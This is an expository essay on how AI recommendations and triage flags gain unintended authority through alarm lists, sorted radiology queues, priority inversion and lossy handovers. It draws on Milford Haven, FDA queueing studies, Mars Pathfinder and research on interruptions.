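### How an alarm earns its priority

Plants are supposed to set alarm priorities in a review called rationalization. *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), a technical report from the International Society of Automation, lists what engineers decide in that review for each alarm: the value at which it sounds, the consequence it guards against, the action the operator should take, and the priority. Each plant writes its own rules for combining severity and response time into a priority. An invented set of rules might look like this.

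| Consequence if nobody acts | Under 5 minutes to respond | 5 to 30 minutes | Over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | Medium | Low | Low |
| Minor | Low | Low | No alarm |

If the chlorine pump stops, poorly disinfected water may leave the plant within minutes, so that alarm is high priority. Running out of chlorine would be just as dangerous, but an alarm that gives four days' notice can be low priority. On most days, a suggestion to raise the chlorine dose from 2.0 to 2.4 doesn't need an alarm. When the river is so murky that 2.0 is unsafe, operators do need one, but it should report the turbidity or the chlorine remaining in the water. Engineers can review that kind of alarm in advance, which they can't do in the same way for a recommendation that may mean something different each time it appears.

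HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, adds that every alarm should have a defined response and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. Operators have good reason to pay attention to an alarm that meets these conditions.

### Priorities as configured and as they sound

The usual guideline is that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. *Get your priorities (distribution) straight*, an article from the safety consultancy exida, discusses whether these percentages apply to the alarms configured in the control system or to those that operators hear, a question that often comes up in training. The percentages recommended in ISA-18.2, the American alarm standard, are for alarms as they sound. The two distributions can differ widely because some alarms sound far more often than others.

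Suppose a plant has configured its alarms in exactly the recommended proportions, and that on an ordinary day 160 low, 30 medium and 10 high alarms sound, so high alarms make up 5% of the total. Then a loose switch sets off one of the high alarms 90 more times. Operators hear 100 high alarms out of 290, or about 34%, although nobody has changed a single priority. Some engineers still prefer to control the configured split, so they score every alarm, give high priority to the top 5%, and accept whatever distribution results in the control room. This keeps the review disciplined, but it would not reveal the loose switch.

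*Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016), an Australian undergraduate engineering dissertation, compares about three months of a company's alarm records with the standard. High-priority alarms averaged 25% to 37% of the daily total, depending on the month, and Guy puts the overall excess at five to six times the recommended limit. Low-priority alarms made up only 53% to 63%. Guy treats 300 alarms a day as the most that operators can manage. The total exceeded 300 on 43 of the 92 days he counts, and it exceeded 1,000 on seven days.

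Sorting alarms by priority would have helped more on some bad days than on others. On 1 February 2016, 393 alarms sounded within half an hour, but only 16 were high priority, so an operator who sorted the list could still have found them. On 25 February, 412 of the day's 985 alarms were high priority, and sorting would have helped much less. Guy argues that a needlessly high priority also puts operators under stress to respond faster than the problem requires. This is a small example of the channel explanation, since the operator hurries because of the alarm's rank rather than its content. Guy's records come from one company and count alarms without showing how operators responded to each, so they are better evidence of inflated priorities than of their effects.

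### Milford Haven

The best-known failure of an alarm list preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on Sunday 24 July 1994. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a severe electrical storm upset several units that morning, and lightning started a fire that shut down the unit supplying the others. Staff then shut down every unit in the cracking complex except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. An outlet valve on one of the cracker's vessels was shut, although the control system showed it as open, and pumps kept filling the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and the flare line, which engineers had not designed for it. The liquid passed through the drum meant to catch it, and the drum's outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of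 hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded, about five hours after the trouble began.

Alarms had been sounding throughout those hours. HSE's full 1997 investigation report found that the two operators faced 275 of them in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Guy's dissertation, following the standard, defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and this was about 25 times that rate. The investigators also found that the refinery had ranked its alarms poorly, so the rankings did little to help the operators choose which to deal with.

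Better ranking would not have opened the valve, and the false reading would have misled people even with a perfect alarm list. HSE's summary also cites poor maintenance, a plant modification made without assessing its consequences, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The alarm flood made these failures harder to recover from but did not cause them.

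Milford Haven fits poorly with the claim that people treat whatever enters an urgent list as urgent. Two people cannot respond properly to 275 alarms in 11 minutes, so most of those alarms must have had very little authority. But each one still took up some attention and screen space, so a trivial alarm with a high priority can do harm even if the operator dismisses it at once.

### AI advice in an alarm list

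Neither Milford Haven nor Guy's records involved AI, so applying their lessons to advisory outputs is an analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because operators have the same limited time whether a message comes from a level switch or a language model.

A developer who wants operators to see a recommendation may find it easiest to send it through the alarm system, which already has a sound, a colour and an acknowledge button. The software then requires a priority for the message. Without a rationalization review, the developer may be tempted to base it on the model's confidence score, even though that score measures how likely the model is to be right and priority should reflect how soon someone must act. For example, a model may assign 98% confidence to the claim that a slightly lower dose would save money, but the operator could read this tomorrow without any harm.

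Once the message is in the list, the operator is expected to attend to it, though no one has justified this. The message also uses up some of the operator's capacity to handle alarms. If the model recalculates the dose every ten minutes and sends a message each time, it produces 144 messages a day. Guy gives the standard's target range as 150 to 300 alarms a day for one operating position, so the model alone would use nearly all of the lower figure. Wilmington's eight notifications a day would use about 5% of it.

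In Amazu and colleagues' formaldehyde simulator, alarms seemed to outweigh a supervisor's advice, but that doesn't show how operators would treat AI advice. A direct test would give two groups of operators the same recommendations, some of them wrong. One group would see them among the alarms and the other in a separate panel. The test would also vary whether the message names a model or a colleague as its source. If placement is the main reason operators follow the advice, they should follow more of the wrong advice when it appears among the alarms, and the named source should matter little. If deference to machines is the main reason, the source should matter more than the placement.

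### How sorting moves waiting from one case to another

The case is stronger for work lists because much of it follows from arithmetic. Suppose scans arrive at random, eight an hour on average, and one radiologist reads them all. Each scan takes six minutes on average, and the reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), so the radiologist is busy 80% of the time.

A newly arrived scan has an 80% chance of finding the radiologist at work on another one, which will take six more minutes on average. The six minutes do not shrink with the time already spent, because under an exponential distribution a scan that has already taken a while is no closer to being finished. The expected delay from the scan in hand is therefore 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 minutes. The rest of the wait comes from scans already in the queue and, for low-ranked scans, from those that arrive later and go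 ahead of them. If the radiologist reads in order of arrival, the mean wait is

4.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 24 minutes.

Now let AI software flag a fraction f of the scans as urgent. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand, then takes flagged scans before unflagged ones. Flagged scans take up 0.8f of the radiologist's time, and the mean waits become

flagged: 4.8 / (1 − 0.8f)

unflagged: 4.8 / [(1 − 0.8f)(1 − 0.8)]

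These formulas simplify those in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a study by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software.

| Share of scans flagged | Mean wait if flagged (minutes) | Mean wait if not flagged (minutes) | Added wait for an urgent scan the AI missed (minutes) |
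|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.2 | 26.1 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| 50% | 8 | 40 | 16 |
| 90% | 17.1 | 85.7 | 61.7 |
| All | 24 | – | – |

The mean wait over all scans is 24 minutes in every row. Sorting doesn't make the radiologist faster, so every minute saved on flagged scans is added to the wait for the others. If the software flags 10% of scans, the delay is spread over many unflagged scans, and each waits about two minutes longer. If it flags half, an urgent scan that it missed waits 16 minutes longer than it would have without AI, and 32 minutes longer than if the software had flagged it.

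The last column shows how much effective authority the sorting has when it is wrong. The software may have no intended authority, since it makes no diagnosis, recommends no treatment and leaves every scan for the radiologist to read. Its supplier can truthfully say that it only sorts. Yet a patient whose condition the software misses waits 40 minutes without anyone having decided on the delay.

The average wait for urgent scans hides the delay to patients the software misses, because there are few of them. If the software catches 95% of urgent scans, their average wait is 6.3 minutes when it flags a tenth of the list and 9.6 minutes when it flags half, compared with 24 minutes without flagging. But the one urgent patient in twenty whom it misses waits 26 minutes in the first case and 40 in the second.

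The order of a list has the most authority in busy departments, which also have the strongest reasons to buy triage software. At 80% load, unflagged scans wait five times as long as flagged ones, whatever share the software flags, and at 90% load they wait ten times as long. In a quieter department with five scans an hour, the mean wait without AI is only six minutes, so reordering the list can save or add little time.

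### Triage software in radiology

An earlier FDA model gives an optimistic version of this calculation. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) assumed ten-minute readings, an 80% load, disease in one scan in ten, and a radiologist who stops reading the current scan when a flagged one arrives. In the model, software that caught 95% of diseased scans and wrongly flagged 12% of the rest cut the average wait for patients with the disease by about 36 minutes, from a mean of 40. The saving disappears if the software flags every scan, because the list returns to order of arrival.

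That model contained only one disease. Real lists contain several, and hospitals have begun to run several triage products at once. The FDA had cleared more than 87 such products by the time of the 2025 study. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a list of brain scans with three emergencies, which they ranked for illustration from most to least urgent: a blocked major artery, subarachnoid bleeding and subdural bleeding. Software looked for the blocked artery and subdural bleeding, but not for subarachnoid bleeding.

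In the simulated hospital, patients with subarachnoid bleeding waited longest, although their condition was the second most urgent and no one had decided to put them last. They were last because the hospital had no product to detect their condition, which has the same effect in a sorted queue as a product that always returns a negative result. Ranking the flagged conditions among themselves made almost no difference to these patients, who were behind both flagged groups either way.

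The result occurs because, when all scans take equally long to read, sorting shortens the mean wait for a condition only if the software flags a larger share of scans with that condition than of scans overall. On the study's inputs, the two products together flag about 23% of all scans but only about 7% of those with subarachnoid bleeding, and they flag those by mistake. If every scan takes half an hour to read and the department is at 80% load, then by the formulas above, sorting adds about 20 minutes to these patients' mean wait of two hours. In the simulation, patients with subarachnoid bleeding waited less as the software for subdural bleeding raised more false alarms, because those alarms moved more of these patients up the list.

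When the simulated hospital had software only for blocked arteries, patients with blocked arteries always gained more time than patients with subdural bleeding lost. The delay for subdural bleeding stayed under about 15 minutes at the setting that saved the most time, but rose to about 50 minutes when the software flagged far more scans. When the hospital added a second product, for subdural bleeding, those patients gained time instead of losing it. Delays caused by the first purchase can therefore push a hospital into buying more triage software. Mastrianni and colleagues had no clinical records to confirm the model for several products, although others had checked the single-disease version against real data.

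Measured effects on reading times vary widely. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites a study in which the mean time to report on scans for bleeding in the brain fell from 75 to 69 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, a review, cites a fall in report times from 67 to 59 minutes. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect such bleeding fell from 512 minutes to 19. Differences in backlog probably explain much of this range, since moving a scan to the front of the queue can save far more time when the wait would have been eight hours than when it would have been one hour. These averages don't show how long missed cases waited.

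A recent trial at a Singapore hospital had larger effects still, but sorting was only part of the cause. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists report on 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week gap, the radiologists reported on the same X-rays in an order set by AI, which also helped to draft the reports. The mean time from the start of a session to a finished report fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 minutes for normal ones. Sorting alone should have delayed the normal X-rays, so faster report writing must explain part of the improvement.

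The effect of the sorting is clearer from the gaps between the groups. Critical X-rays took 86% as long as normal ones in the first session and 47% as long in the second, so they moved ahead, although there were only 28 of them. The 442 X-rays the software ranked urgent took 79 minutes, only nine fewer than the normal ones. With 45% of the list marked urgent or critical, most of the marked X-rays gained little from their rank.

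The same trial helps separate the channel explanation from the deference explanation. Radiologists removed at least one of the AI's suggested findings in 47% of cases, so they were hardly deferring to it on content. They still read the X-rays in the order it had set, because that was the procedure. An emergency the AI missed could therefore be read last, however often the radiologists disagreed with its findings.

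### When more alerts carry less weight

One objection to the channel explanation is alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. In its article, exida warns that if too many alarms are high priority, "effectively none of the alarms are high priority". HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms at Milford Haven made the operators' response less effective. If this objection is right, AI advice placed among the alarms may gain some authority at first, then lose it and reduce the authority of the real alarms as well.

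Triage software can cause this kind of overload even when it is accurate, because most patients don't have the condition it looks for. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated the chest X-ray list of a Hamburg university hospital with two settings of the same software. About 3.8% of patients had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Their reported error rates imply the following for every 1,000 X-rays.

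| | Stricter setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs flagged (of 38) | 31 | 36 |
| Collapsed lungs missed | 7 | 2 |
| False alarms | 48 | 192 |
| Share of flags that are right | 39% | 16% |

The more sensitive setting finds five more patients but raises 144 more false alarms. If each flag also sent a message to a doctor's phone, five in six messages would be wrong, and a busy doctor would have good reason not to respond right away.

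Fatigue weakens an alarm list because an alarm depends on someone choosing to respond. The flags that sort a work list have the same effect on a radiologist who has lost all faith in them as on one who trusts them, as long as both take the next scan from the top. Flagging too many scans also makes the rest wait longer. When the software flags 90% of the list, flagged scans are read only seven minutes sooner, while the unflagged 10% wait almost an hour and a half. Doctors who ignored the order and chose scans themselves would remove this delay, along with any benefit from the sorting.

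The claim that people treat whatever enters an urgent list as urgent is therefore plausible for an alarm list with few alarms, most of them correct, but false when alarms flood the list. For a work list, whether people believe the ranking hardly matters as long as they follow the order.

### A stated response for every alarm

The oldest control is to refuse alarm status to any message without a defined response. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven Incident Summary 24 Jul 94* recommends that plants document the necessary response to each alarm and limit the number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor. To give AI advice alarm status, engineers would have to write down what happens if the operator ignores the message, how long the operator has to act, and what the operator should do. For a message such as "Consider raising chlorine to 2.4", they will usually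 be unable to say what happens if the operator ignores it.

The documented response to an AI message should also not be "accept". If the operator is required to carry out a recommendation, the plant has turned advice into an instruction. A response such as "Check the turbidity reading against a hand sample, then decide on the dose" leaves the decision to the operator. This takes more of the operator's time, which is a good reason to have few such messages.

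A single review will go out of date. The ISA report warns that alarm systems can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, and a model retrained every few months may change faster than either. Plants should therefore count the messages that sound, by source and priority, and repeat the review when the model's share grows.

### A separate list for advice

A plant can also keep recommendations out of the alarm list and show them in a separate panel, without sound or alarm colours. Wilmington does something similar by sending its notifications to a phone in time for the operator's rounds. The operator then reads the advice when there is time to consider it, and the alarm list remains reserved for alarms.

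The risk of keeping advice in a separate list from alarms is that nobody looks at it, as happened at first with several participants in the formaldehyde simulator. This hardly matters if the advice offers only a small saving on chlorine. If missing a message would be dangerous, the condition behind it needs an alarm with its own reviewed priority, and the advice can appear beside that alarm as one possible response. The model should not be able to move its own messages between the two lists.

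A separate list does not solve the problem for triage software, because its purpose is to change the order of the work. Some hospitals could show flags beside the scans without reordering them, but patients whose scans the software flags correctly would then lose part of the benefit.

### Limits on the share flagged

The queue calculation supports limiting how many cases the software may flag in a sorted list. If it flags 10% of cases, a missed urgent case waits about two minutes longer, which most departments would accept because a correctly flagged one waits 19 minutes less. If it flags 50%, the delay and the saving are both 16 minutes.

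The Hamburg simulation suggests that a limit need not harm urgent patients, even though it requires stricter software that misses more of them. The mean time to a report for a collapsed lung was 35.6 minutes with the stricter setting and 36.7 minutes with the more sensitive one. The longest times were 1,178 and 1,293 minutes. The sensitive setting missed fewer patients, but those it missed probably had more false alarms ahead of them.

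A rigid percentage limit would be a mistake, though. After a motorway pile-up, far more than 10% of scans may be urgent, and software that had used up its quota would send the next casualty's scan to the back of the queue. It would be safer to have the limit prompt a person to check the list and decide whether the day is unusual or the software has gone wrong. The right limit also depends on workload, so a department that loses a radiologist should expect the same share of flags to delay its unflagged patients more.

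### A maximum wait for unflagged items

Baltruschat and colleagues tested a rule that directly protects cases the AI misses. Any X-ray that had waited longer than a set time moved to the front of the list, regardless of the AI's finding. For collapsed lungs, the times from X-ray to report, in minutes, were as follows.

| Order of the list | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 |
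| AI sorting | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| AI sorting with a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 |
| Sorting by a perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 |

The rule added about three minutes to the mean wait and cut the longest wait by more than three hours. That is a very good trade, and it requires no improvement in the AI. The longest waits were still longer than without AI, however. For a collapsed lung the difference was 89 minutes, and for the other findings the longest wait was between 1,279 and 1,357 minutes, compared with 902 to 932 in order of arrival. These figures are simulated from one hospital's data, and a real radiologist might have spotted some of the forgotten cases sooner.

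A maximum wait also works well when the department falls far behind. As more scans pass the limit, they move to the front of the list regardless of their flags, and the AI's ranking gradually stops affecting the order. A waterworks could apply the same rule to its maintenance list, so that an inspection the model keeps ranking thirty-first moves to the top after, say, three weeks. The supervisor could still postpone the inspection, but would have to decide to do so.

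## What priority inversion in computers shows about low-ranked advice

Even if a plant ranked every message correctly, with the chlorine recommendation near the bottom of the list, the recommendation could still delay an urgent alarm. Engineers who write real-time software, which must meet fixed deadlines, call this fault priority inversion, meaning that a high-priority task waits because of a lower-priority one. Inflated priorities and overloaded lists, by contrast, come from how people assign ranks. Mathematical proofs support the remedies for priority inversion among tasks on a processor, but the analogy to operators and advice holds only in part.

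### Three tasks and one lock

A processor that runs one task at a time normally picks the ready task with the highest priority. If a higher-priority task becomes ready, the processor sets the current one aside, which is called preemption. If the processor preempts a task that is halfway through updating a table, another task that reads the table may get a mixture of old and new values. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which a task must take before using the table. Any other task that needs the table waits until the lock is free. The work a task does while holding a lock is called its critical section.

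Suppose a low-priority task holds the lock and needs 2 more milliseconds to finish its critical section. A high-priority task preempts it and then needs the same table. Some waiting is unavoidable here, but it should last only 2 milliseconds. Before the low task can finish, however, a middle-priority task becomes ready. It has no use for the table, but it outranks the low task, so the processor runs it for its full 50 milliseconds. Only then does the low task get the time to finish and release the lock. The high task has waited

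50 + 2 = 52 milliseconds.

The processor followed the priorities at every step, and no one changed them. If more middle-priority tasks kept arriving, the high-priority task's wait would have no fixed limit.

### The Mars Pathfinder resets

In 1997 this fault repeatedly reset the computer of NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft after it landed on Mars. The fullest account is *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997), an email by the leader of the flight software team. The computer exchanged data with its instruments in cycles of an eighth of a second. A task named bc_sched prepared the exchanges for the next cycle and had almost the highest priority in the system. Another task, bc_dist, distributed the data that had just arrived and ranked slightly lower. ASI/MET, the task for the weather instruments, ranked far below both.

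Several medium-priority tasks preempted the weather task before it had finished releasing a lock inside the operating system. bc_dist then needed the same lock to send the weather task its latest data, so it had to wait while more medium-priority tasks ran. In every cycle, bc_sched checked that bc_dist had finished. This time it had not, so bc_sched declared an error and the computer reset itself. The spacecraft kept the data it had collected, but the reset ended the activities that controllers on Earth had commanded and delayed the rest of that day's work until the next day.

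The engineers repeatedly ran the same activities on a laboratory copy of the system, with a tool that recorded what each task was doing. The fault appeared in less than 18 hours, and the recording made the cause obvious. The operating system, VxWorks, had an option to prevent this kind of delay, but its maker, Wind River, had left it off by default for this type of lock to improve performance. Reeves's team had turned on such protection elsewhere in the software but had missed this case. To turn it on here, they had to change a global variable that affected every lock of the same type created afterwards, so they asked Wind River to analyse the side effects and tested the whole system extensively before sending the change to Mars.

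The team had seen the problem before the landing but could not reproduce it, and treated it as less urgent than work on the landing. According to Reeves, it occurred only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were busy. Data rates on Mars were higher than the best case the team had tested. The team would not have found the fault by reviewing priorities either, since a weather instrument should rank below the tasks that keep a spacecraft running.

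### Priority inheritance

The option the engineers turned on was priority inheritance. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, analysed it along with a stricter rule, the priority ceiling. Their proofs apply to a single processor and to tasks with fixed assigned priorities. They also assume that tasks release all their locks by the time they finish and never pause themselves, and that each task's critical sections are either separate or nested.

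Under priority inheritance, a task that blocks a higher-priority task runs at that task's priority until it leaves its critical section. In the example, the low task inherits the high task's priority as soon as the high task needs the lock. The middle task can no longer preempt the low task, so the high task waits 2 milliseconds instead of 52. The middle task must wait for a task that normally ranks below it. Goodenough and Sha (1988), in *The Priority Ceiling Protocol*, describe that delay as a tradeoff for avoiding indefinite delays to high-priority tasks.

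With several locks the wait can be longer, but it still has a limit. If *n* lower-priority tasks could block the high task through *m* locks, the high task waits for at most min(*n*, *m*) critical sections. Each lower task can block it only once, because the high task takes over the processor as soon as the lower one leaves its critical section. Each lock can cause only one wait, because only one task can hold it at a time. With three lower tasks and four locks, for example, the high task waits for at most three critical sections.

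Priority inheritance does not prevent deadlock, in which tasks wait for each other forever. Suppose the low-priority task holds lock B and will soon need lock A. The high-priority task preempts it, takes A and then needs B. The low-priority task inherits the high priority and resumes, but it cannot continue without A, which the high-priority task holds. Each task is now waiting for a lock the other holds, and changing their priorities would not release either lock.

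### The priority ceiling

The second rule adds a check before a task takes any lock. Each lock has a ceiling, which is the priority of the most important task that may ever use it. A task may take a free lock only if its own priority is higher than the ceilings of all the locks that other tasks hold.

In the deadlock example, both tasks use both locks, so both ceilings equal the high task's priority. The high task requests A while the low task holds B. Although A is free, the system denies the request because the high task's priority must exceed B's ceiling, not just equal it. The low task inherits the high task's priority, takes A, finishes with both locks and releases them. The high task then continues.

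The check works in general because a task that ranks above a lock's ceiling never uses that lock. If it ranks above the ceilings of all the locks held by other tasks, it will never need any of them, so a circle of waiting tasks cannot form. The check also prevents a second lower task from entering a critical section that could block the high task while the first is still in one, so the high task waits for at most one critical section. If it needs two locks that two lower tasks use for 2 and 3 milliseconds, it may wait up to 5 milliseconds under inheritance, but no more than 3 under the ceiling.

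| | No protection | Priority inheritance | Priority ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High task's wait in the first example | 52 ms | 2 ms | 2 ms |
| Most critical sections it may wait for | No fixed limit on the delay | min(*n*, *m*) | 1 |
| Deadlock between tasks | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| What programmers must know in advance | Nothing | Nothing | Which tasks may use each lock |

The ceiling sometimes makes a task wait for a free lock that it could have taken safely. Sha and colleagues accept this extra delay because the ceiling makes the worst-case delay much shorter.

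In *Against priority inheritance*, Yodaiken (2002) argues that inheritance adds complicated machinery to compensate for poor design, and that programmers should keep critical sections short or avoid sharing data. For very short sections, he prefers to forbid preemption, which is simpler and faster. Sha and colleagues also consider this suitable, but only for very short sections, because it delays even urgent tasks that do not need the lock. For long jobs of low importance, Yodaiken recommends dividing the work into parts and checking for urgent requests between them.

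### An operator's attention as the shared resource

In a control room, the scarce resource is the operator's attention. For example, the operator at the waterworks might open a dialog at 10:00 to confirm the recommended dose of 2.4 milligrams per litre. The dialog requires several readings and a written reason, takes four minutes, and cannot be set aside. At 10:00:30, an alarm sounds that the operator must answer within three minutes, but the dialog keeps the operator busy until 10:04, 30 seconds past the deadline.

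Priority inheritance would keep other interruptions from prolonging the delay. If a five-minute phone call had also come in, giving the dialog the alarm's rank would make the call wait, and the operator would be free at 10:04 instead of 10:09, which is still too late. The priority ceiling would at best prevent a second dialog from adding to the delay, but the first already delays the operator past the deadline. Both rules limit how many critical sections an urgent task waits for, but neither shortens a critical section.

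Sha and colleagues' test for deadlines gives a more useful design rule. For the most important task, the time it needs plus the longest time a lower-priority task can block it must fit within its deadline. If dealing with the alarm takes one minute of the three available, no piece of advice may hold the operator for more than two minutes. That assumes no other urgent alarm at the same time, so a safer limit would be shorter. Engineers should already have the response times from their alarm review. They would have to measure how long the dialogs take, preferably on a busy shift, because the Pathfinder fault did not appear under lighter loads.

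A dialog that the operator cannot set aside is equivalent to forbidding preemption, which the engineers who disagree about priority inheritance agree is suitable only for very short critical sections. A two-second "Set dose to 2.4?" may be acceptable, but a four-minute form should let the operator leave at any point, or at least between short steps. If the operator leaves, the recommendation must have no effect until someone returns to it. Otherwise it could take effect without approval, and the operator would have only a chance to veto it.

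Some industrial software has windows that block other work. AVEVA's *Modal windows and the ShowGraphic() function* (2024), a manual page for a widely sold operator interface, describes pop-up windows that stop the rest of a script from running until someone closes them, and operators cannot close the windows underneath first. The page does not describe any effect on alarms, so it shows only that designers can easily build such a dialog. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises in its 2020 control-room guidelines, NUREG-0700, that an alert about a step in a computerized procedure should not automatically remove what the user is looking at, and that users should be able to move freely between steps.

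AI agents that work in parallel raise the same problem because they can all need the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. A waiting question doesn't occupy the human, and the agent can meanwhile do other parts of its task or search for the answer itself. If the search succeeds, the agent withdraws the question. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimated how the tasks in each pair would delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model gives every answer the same length, so it doesn't cover a case like the four-minute dialog.

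Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking calculated separately for each agent is always optimal. In an invented example that shows why other questions matter, each answer takes one minute.

| Question | Needed within | Cost of each minute late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 minutes | 3 |
| B | 1 minute | 1 |
| C | 1 minute | 2 |

If only A and B are waiting, the operator should answer B and then A, and neither will be late. If C is waiting too, the best order is C, A, B, which has a penalty of 2, while every other order has a penalty of at least 4. Adding C therefore puts A ahead of B, although A and B are unchanged. A model that ranks its own messages without seeing the rest of the queue could not get both cases right.

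Even with better ordering, an agent must still choose when to interrupt. *Calm Agent* (2026), which studies how agents should seek a busy person's attention, suggests that they signal urgent questions more strongly and keep those that can wait available without drawing attention to them. Grouping questions reduces interruptions, but an urgent question may then have to wait for the rest of its group.

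### What interruption costs a person

A processor can resume an interrupted task from exactly where it stopped, but people often cannot. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), had 300 students repeat seven short steps in a fixed order, using the word UNRAVEL as a reminder. From time to time, the students were interrupted and had to type a few characters. Interruptions that averaged 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which students resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it. Students made no more errors within the steps themselves, so the interruptions had not made them less careful in general.

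Practice helps people resume interrupted tasks. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) interrupted either a quarter or three-quarters of their participants' five-step tasks, once or three times each. People whose tasks were interrupted most often resumed faster and more accurately than those interrupted least. But they were slower on uninterrupted tasks, perhaps because they were always preparing for the next interruption. Radović and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people forgot to return to the first task.

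The timing of an interruption also matters. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025), people needed an extra 485 milliseconds to resume when interrupted before the second part of a task, and 639 milliseconds when interrupted before the third. Delays this short hardly matter to a chlorine plant, but a skipped check might, so the errors in Altmann and colleagues' experiment are the better reason for care. The students in that experiment had to remember their place, however, so a dialog that shows users their place should cause fewer errors.

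An operator therefore needs more help resuming an interrupted task than a processor does. The dialog should keep the readings already entered and mark the unfinished step. The NRC recommends something similar for computer failures, such as printing a status sheet every minute so that staff who switch to paper procedures know which steps are complete. The screen should also show whether the recommendation is still current. If the river cleared while the operator was dealing with the alarm, resuming at the same point would mean confirming an outdated dose. It would be safer for the system to withdraw the old recommendation and make a new one.

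The analogy also understates what operators can do. An operator can abandon a badly designed dialog, use another screen or ask a colleague to take the alarm. With two operators on shift, the limits proved for a single processor no longer apply directly. These options make a complete blockage less likely, but a plant should not depend on someone finding one within three minutes.

### Order and permission

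The more serious limit of the analogy is that scheduling only determines when tasks run. A low-priority task that inherits a high priority runs sooner, but it gains no access to data or equipment that it could not already use. Priority inversion can therefore explain how a piece of advice delays an alarm, but not how "consider 2.4" becomes an instruction. Even if a system schedules every task correctly, it could still deliver the wrong dose. Preventing that requires separate rules on which data may influence which actions.

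Limiting a model's permissions does not prevent priority inversion. A model that cannot change a setpoint can still produce a window that keeps the operator from responding to an alarm. An engineer who checked only what the model could write to the controls would wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

The similar names "priority ceiling" and "authority ceiling" can also mislead. A priority ceiling is set on a lock. While one task holds that lock, another task can take a different lock only if its priority is above the ceiling. An authority ceiling is the highest level of authority a message may ever reach, whoever passes it on. Proofs about priority ceilings don't show whether an authority ceiling will work.

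### A rise in rank that ends by itself

The way priority inheritance raises a task's rank carries over best to low-ranked advice. The low-priority task never rises above the priority of the task it is holding up. The increase is temporary, and the system removes it automatically.

Removing the raised priority correctly is difficult. In the 1990 version of the rule, a task leaving a critical section returned to the priority it had on entering. Yodaiken points out that this fails if the task holds two locks. If a low-priority task takes lock A, then lock B, and a high-priority task starts waiting for A, the low-priority task returns to its old priority when it releases B. The high-priority task is still waiting for A, and a medium-priority task can again preempt the one holding it. Early versions of VxWorks had the opposite fault. They kept the raised priority until the task had released all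 its locks, so it could keep delaying other tasks after the reason for raising its priority was gone. A correct system recalculates the priority at each release, giving the task the highest priority among the tasks it is still blocking, or its own if that is higher.

Software that serves language models can use temporary rises in priority, like the maximum wait for X-rays, to keep long requests from waiting indefinitely behind short ones. In *Chimera* (2026), a request that the scheduler has passed over too many times in a row moves ahead of all normal requests for a fixed number of rounds, then returns to the ordinary order.

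A waterworks could treat advice the same way. Suppose the turbidity alarm sounds while the operator is halfway through entering a dose the model recommended, and the operator must complete or cancel that change before doing anything else with the pump. The software could then bring the dialog forward, at the alarm's rank and no higher, until the operator confirms or cancels. The next recommendation would start at the lowest rank again. The software would raise the rank only when it detects a waiting alarm, regardless of how urgent the model rates its advice.

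Priority increases that people make by hand also need an expiry time. During a storm, a supervisor might reasonably raise the priority of all the model's messages for the night. Without an expiry time, that setting may still be in place months later, in dry weather, when the staff on shift don't know why a suggestion to save a little chlorine appears above a pump fault.

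## The view that advice loses its label as it is passed on

A recommendation can become an instruction by being passed on enough times, even if nobody trusts the model too much and no list ranks the advice too high. People and programs tend to shorten what they forward, and they usually cut the doubts and the name of the source first, because the next reader can act without them. Eventually a reader cannot tell whether the recommendation was a guess or a finding.

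| Step | Text the next reader receives | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | "Estimate 2.1 to 2.7, best value 2.4; turbidity sensor overdue for calibration" | Nothing |
| Notification | "Increase chlorine to 2.4" | The range and the sensor problem |
| Shift log | "Chlorine to go to 2.4 tonight" | The model as the source |
| Summary for the night shift | "Dose: 2.4" | The fact that someone still had to decide |

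The night operator enters 2.4, believing that a colleague has already decided the dose. People rarely restore a lost label, because someone who reads "Dose: 2.4" has no reason to ask about a range or a sensor. If a caveat had an 80% chance of surviving each handover, it would survive three handovers only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

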